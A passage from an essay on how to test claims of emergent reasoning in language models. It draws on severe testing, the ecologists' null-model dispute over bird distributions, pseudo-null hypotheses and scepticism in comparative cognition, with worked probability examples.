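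Saikali and Berger (1998) warn in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* that tests that must reject every rival often have little power. If a model can reason, and each test independently has an 80% chance of rejecting its rival, three tests will all succeed only 51% of the time and five only 33%. To keep an overall power of 80% with five rivals, each test would need a power of about 96%, which requires many more questions.

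Saikali and Berger show how to recover some of the lost power when the two tests are independent. At the 5% level, one of their methods divides p-values from 0 to 50% into ten bands, each five percentage points wide, and rejects the combined null whenever both p-values fall in the same band. If one of the rivals is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the same band as the other. This keeps the error rate no higher than before. But p-values of 6% and 7% now lead to rejection, while 1% and 7% do not, even though the second pair is stronger evidence against the null. An emergence claim that depended on this rule would be hard to defend, and running more questions is a better use of effort.

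Each rival explanation must also be specific enough to give a p-value. The p-value for memorised answers assumes that having memorised the original questions doesn't help a model at all with the reworded ones. If the model could still recognise many reworded questions and average 45, it would reach 55 about 3% of the time instead of once in 6 billion.

A model might also combine shortcuts. Suppose it has memorised 24 of the answers, can get another 23 from cues, and guesses the rest. It would average about 60 on the original questions, about 42 on the reworded questions, where only the cues help, and 43 on the questions without cues, where only its memory helps. The last two scores are far above the pass mark of 33, so the developer would correctly reject memorisation alone and cues alone, but might then wrongly claim that the model can reason. To catch this, the developer has to block both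 shortcuts in the same test.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo judges whether data support a claim by whether it has passed a severe test. A claim has not passed if researchers have done little or nothing to rule out the ways it could be wrong (Mayo, 2018, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*). *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives two conditions for passing. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have had a high probability of doing worse on the test if it were false.

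The score of 60 meets the first condition for the claim that the model can reason, but not the second. If the model relied on the shortcut, the claim would be false, but the model would probably still score around 60. The reworded questions are a much better test, because a model with the shortcut and no ability would almost certainly have scored below 55 on them. So the claim has passed a severe test against this shortcut, though not yet against others.

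Mayo calls the developer's mistake the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism, which means treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis because one other hypothesis fits much worse. In her example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite factor. But it is very weak evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 50% or 30%.

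Mayo criticizes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. In the running example, the Bayes factor for reasoning against guessing is about 780 billion. That is overwhelming evidence for reasoning by the usual conventions, yet the probability of reasoning was only 0.4 in the calculation with three hypotheses. Mayo accepts that the fallacy is a problem for tests based on Bayes factors, not for Bayesian inference in general. An observer who gives the shortcut a probability from the start avoids the fallacy.

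Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers don't accept Mayo's standard. They hold that once the data have been collected, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable the competing hypotheses made those data, so it makes no difference whether a researcher thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the results. Mayo responds that someone can always construct a hypothesis afterwards that fits the data perfectly. This matters for emergence claims, since developers often notice a jump in scores first and name the ability later. The disagreement has little bearing on exhaustiveness, though, because under either account a score that is equally probable with and without an ability can't show that the ability is there.

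Exhaustive hypotheses are necessary but not sufficient for a severe test in Mayo's sense. "The model's true accuracy is 25% or less" and "it is more than 25%" are exhaustive, but only within a statistical model that assumes, among other things, that the questions are independent. Researchers have to check such assumptions separately. Rejecting the first hypothesis also does not show where the extra accuracy comes from. Mayo (2024), in *Response to Ben Recht’s post*, makes the same point about significance tests generally: a genuine effect is evidence of a discrepancy from the null, not of whatever theory would explain it.

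### Rivals nobody has thought of

The main objection to this requirement is that it is impossible to meet. Researchers can reject only the rivals they have listed, and no list of explanations is ever known to be complete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues from the history of science that even the best scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory by eliminating its competitors, without imagining a quite different later theory that fitted the same evidence. If the standard is a complete list, nobody has ever met it, and it is hardly fair to criticize AI developers for failing to meet it too.

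Zhang and Mayo both give a partial answer. Zhang treats exhaustiveness as relative to the question of interest, and Mayo treats it as relative to a statistical model and background knowledge. For example, a researcher can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure without listing every cause of low blood pressure. This answer works well for claims about scores and relationships. It helps less with a claim about reasoning, because the developer can only complete the list of possibilities by asking a narrower question, and the test then answers only that question.

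Another answer is to keep a catch-all hypothesis open. The observer in the example could set aside a probability of 0.1 for "some other explanation" and shrink the rest in proportion, which leaves the ability with 0.18. But "some other explanation" doesn't predict any particular score, so the observer has to assume how probable it makes each one. If it would make scores of 60 and 55 as probable as the ability does, the probability of the ability is about 64% after those scores. If it would make every score from 0 to 100 equally probable, the figure is about 99%. The near-certainty in the earlier table came from assuming that no other explanation was possible.

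That range is wide, but the exercise is still useful, because even the lower figure is far above the 18% at which the ability started. A developer who has rejected guessing and one shortcut can fairly say that the ability explains the results better than any rival tested so far, and can name those rivals so that critics can see which ones are missing. But the developer can't claim that rejecting guessing rules out every rival.

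Researchers can also design tests that exclude many rival explanations without listing them. Fisher's random assignment guarded against differences in sugar between cups, and also against differences he had never thought of. Similarly, if researchers write new questions after a model's training has finished, the model can't have memorised the answers to those questions from any source. It could still exploit a cue that the new questions share with the old ones.

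## The ecologists' dispute over random models

Ecologists who want to know whether competition decides where bird species live can't assign the species to islands at random, as Fisher could assign cups to treatments. They usually have to rely on observing where species already live. In the late 1970s, some ecologists proposed using a null model, which randomises the data under stated constraints to show how they might look without competition. Others thought the method was badly flawed, and the two sides were still exchanging papers in 2015. Many current doubts about chance baselines come from their arguments.

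### Competition or chance

In *Assembly of Species Communities* (1975), the ecologist Jared Diamond studied birds on New Guinea and nearby islands, especially the Bismarck Archipelago. He found pairs of species that never shared an island. For example, Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove have similar ways of life and overlapping ranges, but no island in the archipelago had breeding populations of both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution and attributed it partly to competition for limited resources.

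Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff objected in *The Assembly of Species Communities* (1979) that the pattern alone was not good evidence of competition. They argued that ecologists first had to reject the null hypothesis that each species had colonised the islands randomly and independently of the others. They were following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science progresses by trying to refute hypotheses. They also thought their colleagues were using competition to explain almost everything. Simberloff later insisted that he had never denied that competition happens. Zhang quotes him as saying, "All I've been addressing is the canons of evidence."

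A rough calculation shows why he had a point. The Bismarck Archipelago has at least 147 species of land birds and 50 islands, which makes 10,731 pairs of species. If every species lived on ten islands picked at random, any given pair would have an 8.3% chance of never meeting, so about 885 pairs would never meet even without competition. Someone who went looking for such pairs would find plenty. Diamond did not pick the cuckoo-doves arbitrarily, though. They are close relatives that live in similar ways, so competition between them should be unusually strong.

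### How the test works

Connor and Simberloff started with a table that had a row for each species and a column for each island. A 1 meant that the species lived on the island and a 0 that it didn't. Shuffling the 1s and 0s gives an imaginary archipelago, which ecologists call a random matrix. Connor and Simberloff allowed only shuffles that met three constraints taken from the real data:

- Each island keeps its observed number of species.
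- Each species keeps its observed number of islands.
- Each species can go only to islands whose number of species is within the range it occupies in reality. A bird that lives only on islands with 30 to 60 species can't move to an island with five.

The researcher then chooses a statistic, a single number that summarises the pattern of interest. For checkerboards, the obvious choice is the number of pairs of species that never share an island. Counting these pairs in every permitted matrix gives the null distribution, which shows how often each count would occur under random colonisation. A large archipelago has too many permitted matrices to list, so researchers sample them.

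Finally, the researcher compares the real archipelago's count with this distribution. Connor and Simberloff argued that if the difference is not statistically significant, there is no strong reason to explain the pattern by competition.

### Fifteen small archipelagos

Zhang illustrates a random matrix with a table of three species and four islands. If we treat this table as the observed data, we can work through the whole test by hand.

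| Species | Island A | Island B | Island C | Island D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Species a and c never share an island, but b shares at least one with each. Only 15 of the 4,096 ways to fill the table with 1s and 0s give the same row and column totals.

Islands A and D each have room for two of the three species, so each leaves one out. If both leave out the same species, it has to live on B and C. It then meets neither of the others, so two pairs never meet. This can happen in three ways. If A and D leave out different species, those two species each need one more island, so one lives on B and the other on C. This can happen in 12 ways. Those two species never meet each other, but the third lives on A and D and meets both. So 12 of the 15 matrices have one pair that never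 meets, and the other three have two such pairs.

The observed archipelago has one such pair. Every permitted matrix has at least one, so the p-value is 1. The test would give the same result even if species a and c fought to the death whenever they met. Even two excluded pairs would have a p-value of 3 in 15, or 20%, so the test has no power on an archipelago with these totals.

The range constraint makes the problem worse. Species b lives only on islands with two species, so it has to stay on A and D, which leaves only six matrices. If the observed archipelago had been one of the three with two excluded pairs, the constraint would have ruled out every matrix except the observed one.

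| Constraints | Permitted matrices | With one excluded pair | With two excluded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column totals | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Totals and range, one excluded pair observed | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Totals and range, two excluded pairs observed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real archipelagos are much larger, and the constraints usually leave the shuffle more freedom. But size doesn't always help. Suppose 50 islands each have exactly one of two species, which makes a perfect checkerboard. If the researcher tests only those two species, no shuffle that keeps one species per island can put them together.

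### Competition hidden in the constraints

Diamond and his colleague Michael Gilpin published a reply in 1982 with seven criticisms. In Zhang's view, perhaps the most serious is that competition may already have influenced how many islands a species lives on, and which kinds. A null model that copies these facts from the data would then include some of the competition it is supposed to exclude.

Suppose that two species would each live on 20 of 50 islands without the other, but competition has cut each to ten, with no overlap. If researchers could run the null model with 20 islands each, the probability of no overlap would be less than one in a million. But the model has to keep each species' observed total, so they must use ten, and the probability rises to 8.3%. A null model built from species that have already competed tends to underestimate competition, a problem that Robert Colwell and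 David Winkler named the Narcissus effect in 1984.

Dropping the constraints would not solve the problem. Large islands usually have more species than small ones, and some species are common for reasons unrelated to competition. A null model that ignored these differences could fail for reasons ecologists already knew. Researchers would like to keep these differences and remove only the effects of competition, but a table of which birds live where doesn't separate the two. To use the right totals, they would have to know how many islands each species would occupy without competition, which is close to what they wanted to find out.

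Zhang notes that every null model needs some constraints, so this difficulty threatens null models of species distributions in general. Ecologists still disagree about whether it invalidates them. Hidden competition makes excluded pairs look less surprising, so it can't explain why an ecologist finds significantly more of them than the model predicts. But a failure to reject the null is hard to interpret. Diamond and Gilpin also disputed what Connor and Simberloff's own analysis showed. They concluded that three of the faunas were grossly non-random and that the test was unworkable for the fourth.

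### Diluting the evidence

Diamond and Gilpin also criticized Connor and Simberloff for testing whole faunas. Competition is most likely within a guild, a group of species that use the same resources. A hawk and a fruit-eating pigeon, for example, are unlikely to keep each other off an island by competing. Including thousands of such pairs in the test can hide a strong effect of competition in a few other pairs.

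The earlier calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a guild has four species, each living on ten of the 50 islands, and no two of them ever share an island. If the species were placed on islands at random, this would happen about four times in a billion. But the guild contributes only six of the 10,731 pairs in the whole fauna. Chance alone would produce about 885 excluded pairs, typically give or take 28, so six more would make no noticeable difference.

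Simberloff and his colleagues later accepted this criticism and revised their models. As Zhang points out, the problem was with a particular null model, not with null models in general. But testing guilds separately means researchers must also choose how to define each guild. They have to base the definition on what the birds eat and how they live, before looking at the map. If they chose species because those species never occur together, the result would be worthless.

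### Processes that cancel out

Diamond and Gilpin require a null model to exclude the process under test and include every other process that matters. Random placement falls well short of this, since which islands a bird lives on may depend on how well it disperses, what habitat it prefers, and which predators, parasites and diseases it encounters.

Leaving these out can hide competition as well as create a false impression of it. Closely related species tend to have similar powers of dispersal, so they often reach the same islands, while competition pushes them apart. Suppose two species each live on ten of 50 islands. If they were spread at random across all 50, they would share two on average. But both can reach only the same 25 islands, which raises the expected overlap to four. Competition then cuts it to two, the number the null model predicts, even though both dispersal and competition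 have strongly affected where the species live.

Zhang relates this to equifinality, the principle that an open system can reach the same final state from different starting points and by different routes. Data that match the null model therefore don't show that the birds colonised the islands at random. Connor and Simberloff accepted this in 1983, writing that without further evidence, probably from experiments, nobody could rule out a particular mechanism or conclude that it had operated.

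Nicholas Gotelli and Gary Graves offered a more modest account of null models in *Null Models in Ecology* (1996). They define a null model as one that generates patterns by randomising ecological data or by drawing at random from a known or imagined distribution. The researcher holds some features of the data constant and lets others vary, to produce the pattern expected without a particular mechanism. This account also defends the method, because if the model is supposed to remove one mechanism and leave the rest roughly as it was, a researcher can use it without believing that birds are distributed over islands at random.

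Zhang doubts that Connor and Simberloff's model can do this, because nobody can guarantee that the retained features capture all the other causes. He thinks it is better to treat random colonisation as an explanation in its own right. The model can then leave out some causes, but rejecting it no longer establishes competition, because random colonisation and competition aren't the only possible explanations. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) treat the missing causes more as a research problem. They want models to include species traits, such as abundance, and site traits, such as habitat suitability. They maintain that null models have provided valuable insights for over 80 years despite the unsolved problems.

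### A single archipelago

Zhang objects that the test compares a distribution of computer-generated archipelagos with a single data point, the real Bismarck Archipelago. He likens this to a drug trial with 30 people in the control group and one in the treatment group, which would have very little statistical power.

This seems to be the weakest of the criticisms. Fisher's tea test also compares one result, the number of cups the lady sorts correctly, with a distribution of possible results. A small test may lack power, but it can still give a valid p-value. A more important difference is that Fisher shuffled the cups himself, which made all 70 sets equally likely under his null. No one assigned the birds to islands at random, so the ecologist has to assume that every permitted matrix is equally likely under random colonisation, which the data can't guarantee. A result from one archipelago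 may also be a poor guide to others, however small its p-value.

### Showing that chance could do it

Zhang still finds a use for null models. He compares Connor and Simberloff's model with one that the economist Thomas Schelling used to study segregation. Schelling placed two groups of people at random on a grid. People moved to the nearest suitable empty square if too few of their neighbours, say less than a third, belonged to their own group. The groups eventually became strongly segregated, even though nobody had demanded a neighbourhood without the other group.

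Schelling's model shows that segregation by itself is not proof of extreme intolerance, because milder preferences could produce it too. It doesn't show that real cities became segregated this way, or that racism is unimportant. Similarly, a null model that reproduces a checkerboard shows that random colonisation could have produced it, so an ecologist who favours competition needs other evidence, such as field observations or experiments.

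This is a useful check on intuition, because people are bad at judging how many striking patterns chance will produce, as the 885 pairs in the Bismarck example suggest. But the check works only if the null model is sensible. In the example with 15 matrices, the model reproduces the excluded pair because its constraints make at least one such pair unavoidable, so the match is very little evidence about whether random colonisation is a plausible explanation.

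### Choosing between null models

Ecologists can choose from many combinations of constraints and statistics, and the choice of statistic can matter as much as the constraints. Gotelli (2000), in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, warns that counting species pairs that never occur together may miss real patterns in noisy data. The checkerboard score has good power to detect pairs that seldom occur together.

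For each pair, the checkerboard score multiplies the number of islands that have only one of the species by the number that have only the other:

(r₁ − S) × (r₂ − S),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of islands that each species occupies and S is the number they share. Ecologists then average over all pairs. If two species each live on ten islands and never meet, their score is 10 × 10 = 100. If they meet on one island, it is 9 × 9 = 81. A single mistaken record would therefore lower the score only modestly, whereas a count of excluded pairs would drop this pair altogether.

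Researchers can choose between tests by building some artificial archipelagos at random and others with competition, then seeing which test distinguishes the two kinds. Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, argue that the main methods of this kind are not a sound guide and that no simple method exists. They also think that the researchers who use these methods have confused type I and type II errors.

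Suppose an ecologist builds archipelagos with islands of different sizes but no competition, then tests them against a null model in which every species is equally likely to settle on every island. The test rejects the null most of the time, and it is right to do so because the islands are not equally attractive. The ecologist might record these rejections as type I errors, since there was no competition to find, but that would mistakenly treat rejection of this null as evidence of competition.

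### From birds to language models

None of these ecologists was writing about AI, so applying their arguments to model evaluations is an extrapolation. It works best for choosing what a null baseline should hold constant. Birds don't settle on every island with equal probability, and language models similarly favour some options over others, so a uniform guesser doesn't resemble a real language model.

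The obvious improvement is a null based on the model's own answer rates, but this can run into the Narcissus effect. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80 of 100 questions. A small model says "yes" half the time, whatever the question, and averages 50. A larger model has learned that "yes" is right 80% of the time. It says "yes" to 80 questions but can't tell which ones deserve it, so it averages

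0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%.

A uniform guesser would score 68 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts. But 68 is exactly the expected score under a null based on the larger model's own answer rates. The smaller model also matches its own null, which is 50. If the researcher compares each model only with its own null, the 18-point difference disappears, although the larger model has learned something that the smaller one hasn't.

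The right null depends on the claim. Suppose each question is whether a pair of drugs is safe to take together. If the developer claims that the model can judge individual pairs, 68% is the right null, because knowing that most pairs are safe doesn't help a patient taking a dangerous one. If the claim is that the model has learned how common safe pairs are, the 68% null already includes that ability, so the developer should instead compare the two models' answer rates with the true rate.

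A researcher can also build this null by shuffling, much as the ecologists did. The researcher keeps the model's 80 "yes" and 20 "no" answers but reassigns them to questions at random. The shuffled scores average 68, and the model needs 76 to pass at the 5% level. If another model answers "yes" to every question, every shuffle scores 80, so the test has no power, as with the perfect checkerboard.

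Evaluators can change the test, which gives them a big advantage over ecologists, who can seldom change the islands they study. If evaluators write a new set with 50 "yes" questions and 50 "no" questions, a model that still says "yes" 80% of the time regardless of the question will average 50 correct answers. A model that can judge individual pairs of drugs should do better.

Dilution can also hide an ability in an AI benchmark. If a model reliably answers 20 questions on one topic but guesses on the other 980 in a four-option benchmark, it will average 265 correct answers, compared with 250 for a guesser, and will beat chance at the 5% level only about one time in four. On the 20 questions alone, a guesser would match its perfect score about once in a trillion tries. But the researcher has to choose the topic in advance, for the same reason that an ecologist has to define a guild before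 looking at the map.

Zhang's complaint about the single archipelago also roughly applies to AI training. A benchmark may have thousands of questions, but developers often train only one large model of a given kind. More questions would give a better estimate of that model's ability, but would not show whether another training run would produce the same ability.

### Ecological validity

Some critics of AI evaluations raise an objection about ecological validity, which is roughly whether a test reflects the tasks and conditions for which an ability matters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) raise it in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* against claims that larger models acquire new cognitive abilities. Despite the word "ecological", this objection is unrelated to random models of bird distributions.

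Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that a model's error on held-out data falls as a power law when developers use more computation to train it. They cite exponents from −0.07 to −0.35 for early experiments, which means that ten times as much computation cuts the error by between about 15% and 55%. This version could be falsified, for example if the error stopped falling. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this can't be falsified, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. If a promised ability fails to arrive, a supporter can always say that the next model will have it.

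That is a good argument against the general hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to every emergence claim. "Models with more than 100 billion parameters can solve these puzzles, and smaller ones can't" is specific enough to test. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves recommend that researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

Even then, they would still worry about ecological validity. Psychologists can interpret human intelligence tests partly because people's scores on different tests are correlated, which suggests that the tests measure a common ability. Tests of whether great apes understand what others are thinking make sense because apes have a history of cooperating and competing. Language models have no such history, and their scores may not be correlated in the same way. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore think reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of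 100 are effectively meaningless.

An evolutionary history may not be the only way to validate a test. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that cognitive ability ultimately shows itself in reliable success in action. If scores on a reasoning test predicted how well models did at real work that requires reasoning, that would be some evidence that the test measures something useful. A better null model wouldn't supply that evidence, because a researcher could know the exact chance level of an IQ test without knowing what a language model's score on it means.

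## Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

Connor and Simberloff wanted ecologists to reject random colonisation before proposing competition. Similarly, critics of AI often ask that nobody credit a language model with reasoning until someone has shown that it isn't just matching patterns. But the choice of a default hypothesis needs some justification, and simplicity may not be enough.

Bausman and Halina use the term "pseudo-null" for a hypothesis that scientists call a null because it is simpler than its rivals. Its supporters insist that it be rejected before anyone accepts a rival, and if it can't be rejected, they accept it as the best explanation.

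### Neutral trees and calculating chimpanzees

In most communities of trees or birds, a few species are common and the rest are rare. Ecologists traditionally attributed this to competition between species that use resources in different ways. Stephen Hubbell proposed instead that every individual, whatever its species, has the same chance of dying, reproducing, migrating or founding a new species. He called this the neutral theory.

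Bausman (2018), in *Modeling*, describes Hubbell's model as a kind of board game. Each square holds one piece, which stands for a tree, and the piece's colour shows its species. On each turn, the player removes a random piece and usually fills the gap with a copy of a random piece from the board, but sometimes draws one from a bag that represents the surrounding region. Colours become common or rare by luck. If the player never used the bag, one colour would eventually fill the board, and a colour that started with 30% of the squares would have a 30% chance of doing so.

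The model fits species abundances very well in some places, especially in tropical forest plots. Hubbell argued in 2006 that an acceptable fit "shifts the burden of proof" to anyone who thinks a more complex theory is necessary.

Bausman and Halina's other example is that chimpanzees prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. Most comparative psychologists think chimpanzees keep track of what others can see. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues think the chimpanzees may just follow rules about behaviour, such as "if there is a clear line from another animal's eye to the food, that animal will defend it". Derek Penn and Povinelli called this behaviour-reading hypothesis the null. They wrote in 2007 that there is no evidence that animals understand other minds until someone rejects it, and concluded that non-human animals reason only about what they can observe.

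Bausman and Halina don't claim that either hypothesis is false. They object to giving it a head start.

### Why statistical nulls are different

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to take a drug or a placebo, then test their memory. Scores will vary within each group because people differ in age, education and much else. The researchers can measure this variation and calculate how large a difference between the groups it would produce if the drug did nothing. The null hypothesis describes that noise, which everyone agrees exists and the researchers have done their best to control. They should therefore check whether it could explain the result before they credit the drug.

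The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that scientists are applying Occam's razor when they favour null hypotheses. Bausman and Halina disagree. They think the null is privileged only because of how the experiment is designed.

Researchers rarely accept the null as an explanation. Physicists announced the Higgs boson when background processes alone had only a 1 in 3.5 million chance of producing the pattern they saw. If the background could easily have produced it, they would have reported only that they lacked evidence for the boson. Treating a failure to reject the null as evidence of no effect is a mistake that Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos call the fallacy of acceptance.

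The neutral theory and behaviour-reading are disputed explanations. Behaviour-reading does not even predict how scores in an experiment would be distributed. Its supporters usually wait until a chimpanzee has passed a test, then suggest a rule that would have let it pass. The statistical nulls in these experiments are about things like the order of trials and where the experimenters put the food.

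Animals undoubtedly learn from behavioural cues, and a supporter could argue that this makes behaviour-reading as well established as experimental noise. But it doesn't show that chimpanzees have the specific rules they would need for a particular test. Likewise, ecologists accept that chance deaths and migration affect how common a species is, but they also accept that competition does.

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd describes the opposite misuse of the word "null", in which scientists apply it to a serious competing hypothesis, so that readers expect good research to reject it. A developer who compares "the model reasons" only with "the model guesses" gets a similar advantage, because almost any capable model can do better than guessing.

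Zhang agrees that the neutral theory is a pseudo-null but objects to Bausman and Halina's replacement. They suggest that the proper statistical null for testing selection is that individuals of different species are scattered at random in space and time. By selection they mean processes, including competition, that depend on differences between species. Zhang points out that random scattering and selection don't cover all the possibilities, which is the flaw he found in Connor and Simberloff's test. He is right, but this barely weakens Bausman and Halina's main argument. They describe the neutral theory and selection as competing explanations that remain after ecologists reject random scattering, and they want the two treated equally.

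### Can simplicity be measured?

Statisticians do have a respectable way to reward simplicity. The Akaike information criterion gives each statistical model a score,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting settings. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter adds two points, so it is worth having only if it makes the data more than e (about 2.7) times as probable. The reason for the penalty is that a model with many parameters can fit accidents in the old data and then predict new data badly. Perhaps pseudo-nulls deserve their privilege because they would win this comparison.

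Bausman and Halina give three replies. First, the criterion selects the best model from a list, and every model on the list may be bad. Second, it measures a different kind of simplicity. Hubbell's theory is simpler because it leaves out a cause, whereas the criterion counts adjustable parameters. Third, Hubbell's neutral model has three adjustable parameters and an older competition model, the broken-stick model, has two, so the criterion treats the neutral model as more complex, and it has to fit the data better to be selected.

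Their final reply is that the criterion compares how well equations fit data and can't identify the underlying mechanism. To illustrate this, Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala imagined a region with two communities so different that no member of either could survive in the other. Selection between the two is as strong as it could be. Yet if each community follows the neutral rules internally, the whole region has the abundances the neutral theory predicts. The two accounts use the same mathematics, so they score the same on the criterion. Hubbell accepted that neutral patterns don't prove neutral processes, but he still thought the burden of proof lay with the other side.

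Appeals to simplicity are ambiguous because a hypothesis can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. Suppose a language model adds three-digit numbers correctly. Memorising the answers is a less impressive explanation than learning to add, but it requires the model to store far more. There are 810,000 such sums, while a procedure for adding column by column needs only a small table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

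### Null models and baseline models

Bausman thinks ecologists came to privilege the neutral theory partly by confusing two ways of using a model. In null modelling, as in the dispute over birds, a scientist leaves out a process to see whether the pattern appears anyway. If it does, the pattern is no longer good evidence for the process, but it isn't evidence that the null model is true.

In baseline modelling, a scientist already accepts that several processes are at work and wants to know how much each contributed in a particular case. The scientist calculates what some of the processes would produce and attributes the rest to the others. For example, physicists take straight-line motion as the baseline and attribute a planet's departure from it to gravity. This method supports stronger conclusions, but only if the baseline processes are operating.

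Hubbell used his model in both ways. In 1979, he used an early version only to argue that a species might be common without being a superior competitor. John Terborgh and his colleagues later found that the same species were the most abundant in five forest plots in Peru, which they thought was very unlikely without competition. Hubbell replied in 2001 that the plots exchanged seeds along a river valley, so a neutral model would predict the overlap. He was still using the model as a null there, but he then noticed that the most common species were even more dominant than it predicted, and he estimated their fitness advantage at 6% from the gap. That estimate is right only if neutral processes produced the rest of the pattern.

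AI researchers can make the same switch without noticing. Suppose a simple program compares each question's wording with a database and picks the option that looks most familiar. It scores 45 on the 100-question test, while the new model scores 60. As a null model, the program shows that this way of matching words isn't enough to reach 60. But the new model might have reasoned through the same questions that the program answered by matching, so researchers can't attribute 45 of the new model's points to word-matching and the other 15 to reasoning without evidence that the model matches words too.

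### When "it only matches patterns" is a pseudo-null

The claim that a model only matches patterns can be a good rival explanation. In the running example, a critic might say that the new model relies on the wording of questions it saw in training. That hypothesis was worth testing, even though the model's score of 55 on the reworded questions refuted it.

The critic might then suggest that the model matches more abstract patterns. That may be true, and it becomes a new rival explanation once the critic specifies which patterns these are and which questions they would fail on. If the critic instead responds to every success by saying that there must have been a pattern, the hypothesis is a pseudo-null, with the same defect as a behaviour-reading rule invented after the chimpanzee has passed.

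Probability theory penalises vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that allows every score from 0 to 100 equally gives each one a probability of about 1%. The hypothesis that the model can reason, which predicted an average of 60, gives the observed score of 55 a probability of nearly 5%. That score therefore favours the reasoning hypothesis over the vague one by almost five to one. Under the pseudo-null strategy, vagueness is an advantage, because a hypothesis that fits every score can never be ruled out.

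The two sides may also end up disagreeing only about words. If matching abstract enough patterns would give the same answers as reasoning on every question anyone could write, no test score can distinguish the two hypotheses. Researchers might still find a difference by studying what happens inside the model, but they would need to say what each hypothesis predicts they will find there.

Believers can make the same mistake. A developer who blames every failure on a badly written prompt makes "the model can reason" just as hard to refute. Sometimes the prompt is to blame, but then the developer should be able to describe a better one and predict that it will raise the score.

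Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, discusses an animal version of the problem. Comparative psychologists often require researchers to reject associative learning (learning that certain events or actions go together) as an explanation before they conclude that an animal can reason about causes. Halina argues that a powerful form of associative learning could explain success on all the standard tests of causal reasoning. She wants researchers to drop the requirement, consider a wider range of hypotheses about how animals process information, and study errors, biases and limits as well as successes.

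Two methods that give an AI model the same right answers often fail on different problems. A model that adds column by column should tend to make mistakes when it has to carry a digit, while one that memorised common sums should do badly with unusual numbers. Experiments that separate shortcuts from abilities often rely on differences like these.

### Is scepticism a sensible default?

The traditional argument for scepticism in animal psychology is Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under this rule, researchers should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The canon is hard to defend as a general law. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that preferring the simpler hypothesis is reasonable only when facts about the case make that hypothesis more likely to be true.

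The record of false alarms is a better argument. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. They compare him with neural networks that identify objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but fail when someone alters the pictures in ways people can't see. The apes that supposedly learned sign language are another example.

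Language models may be especially likely to fool people, since they learn from human writing and produce text that resembles it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common and becoming more so in work on language models. They say that people, including technical experts, automatically attribute human traits to technology. This suggests that researchers should check their first impressions, though it isn't direct evidence of false claims, since a word like "reasoning" can be a useful description.

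Sceptics have made mistakes as well. Early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, because dogs often failed to find a treat that an experimenter had moved out of sight inside a container. Later research found that the container was distracting them, and several other tests now suggest that dogs do have the ability. Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in language models that do badly at arithmetic with large numbers. These models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Splitting text this way makes long sums awkward for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic, and the models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

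Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this kind of error auxiliary oversight, or overlooking an incidental obstacle that prevents a competent model from performing well. They also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, or dismissing a model's method as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one. For example, someone who defines reasoning as whatever people do can reject every model without testing it.

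The history of false alarms can still justify scepticism as a starting probability. Bausman and Halina allow for this, provided that people present it as an argument from evidence and don't call it a null hypothesis. Suppose that four out of five similar claims about AI have turned out to be wrong. A new claim then starts with a probability of 20%. If an experiment produces a result that is 20 times as probable when the claim is true, the figure rises to

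(0.2 × 20) / (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.83.

A sceptic who reasons like this will change their mind gradually as evidence comes in, whereas someone defending a pseudo-null can ignore any evidence short of a refutation. The starting probability should also depend on the type of claim, since a poor record for claims about reasoning is only weak evidence against claims that a model can do addition.

### The costlier mistake

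Neyman and Pearson's comparison of a hypothesis test with a court suggests a more practical way to choose a null. A researcher can ask which mistake would do more harm and design the test to make that mistake rare.

For most emergence claims, it is reasonable to give the null hypothesis the benefit of the doubt, as researchers customarily do by allowing a lower error rate for false claims than for missed abilities. If a journal wrongly reports that a model can reason, other researchers may waste years building on the result, whereas somebody will probably find an overlooked ability later.

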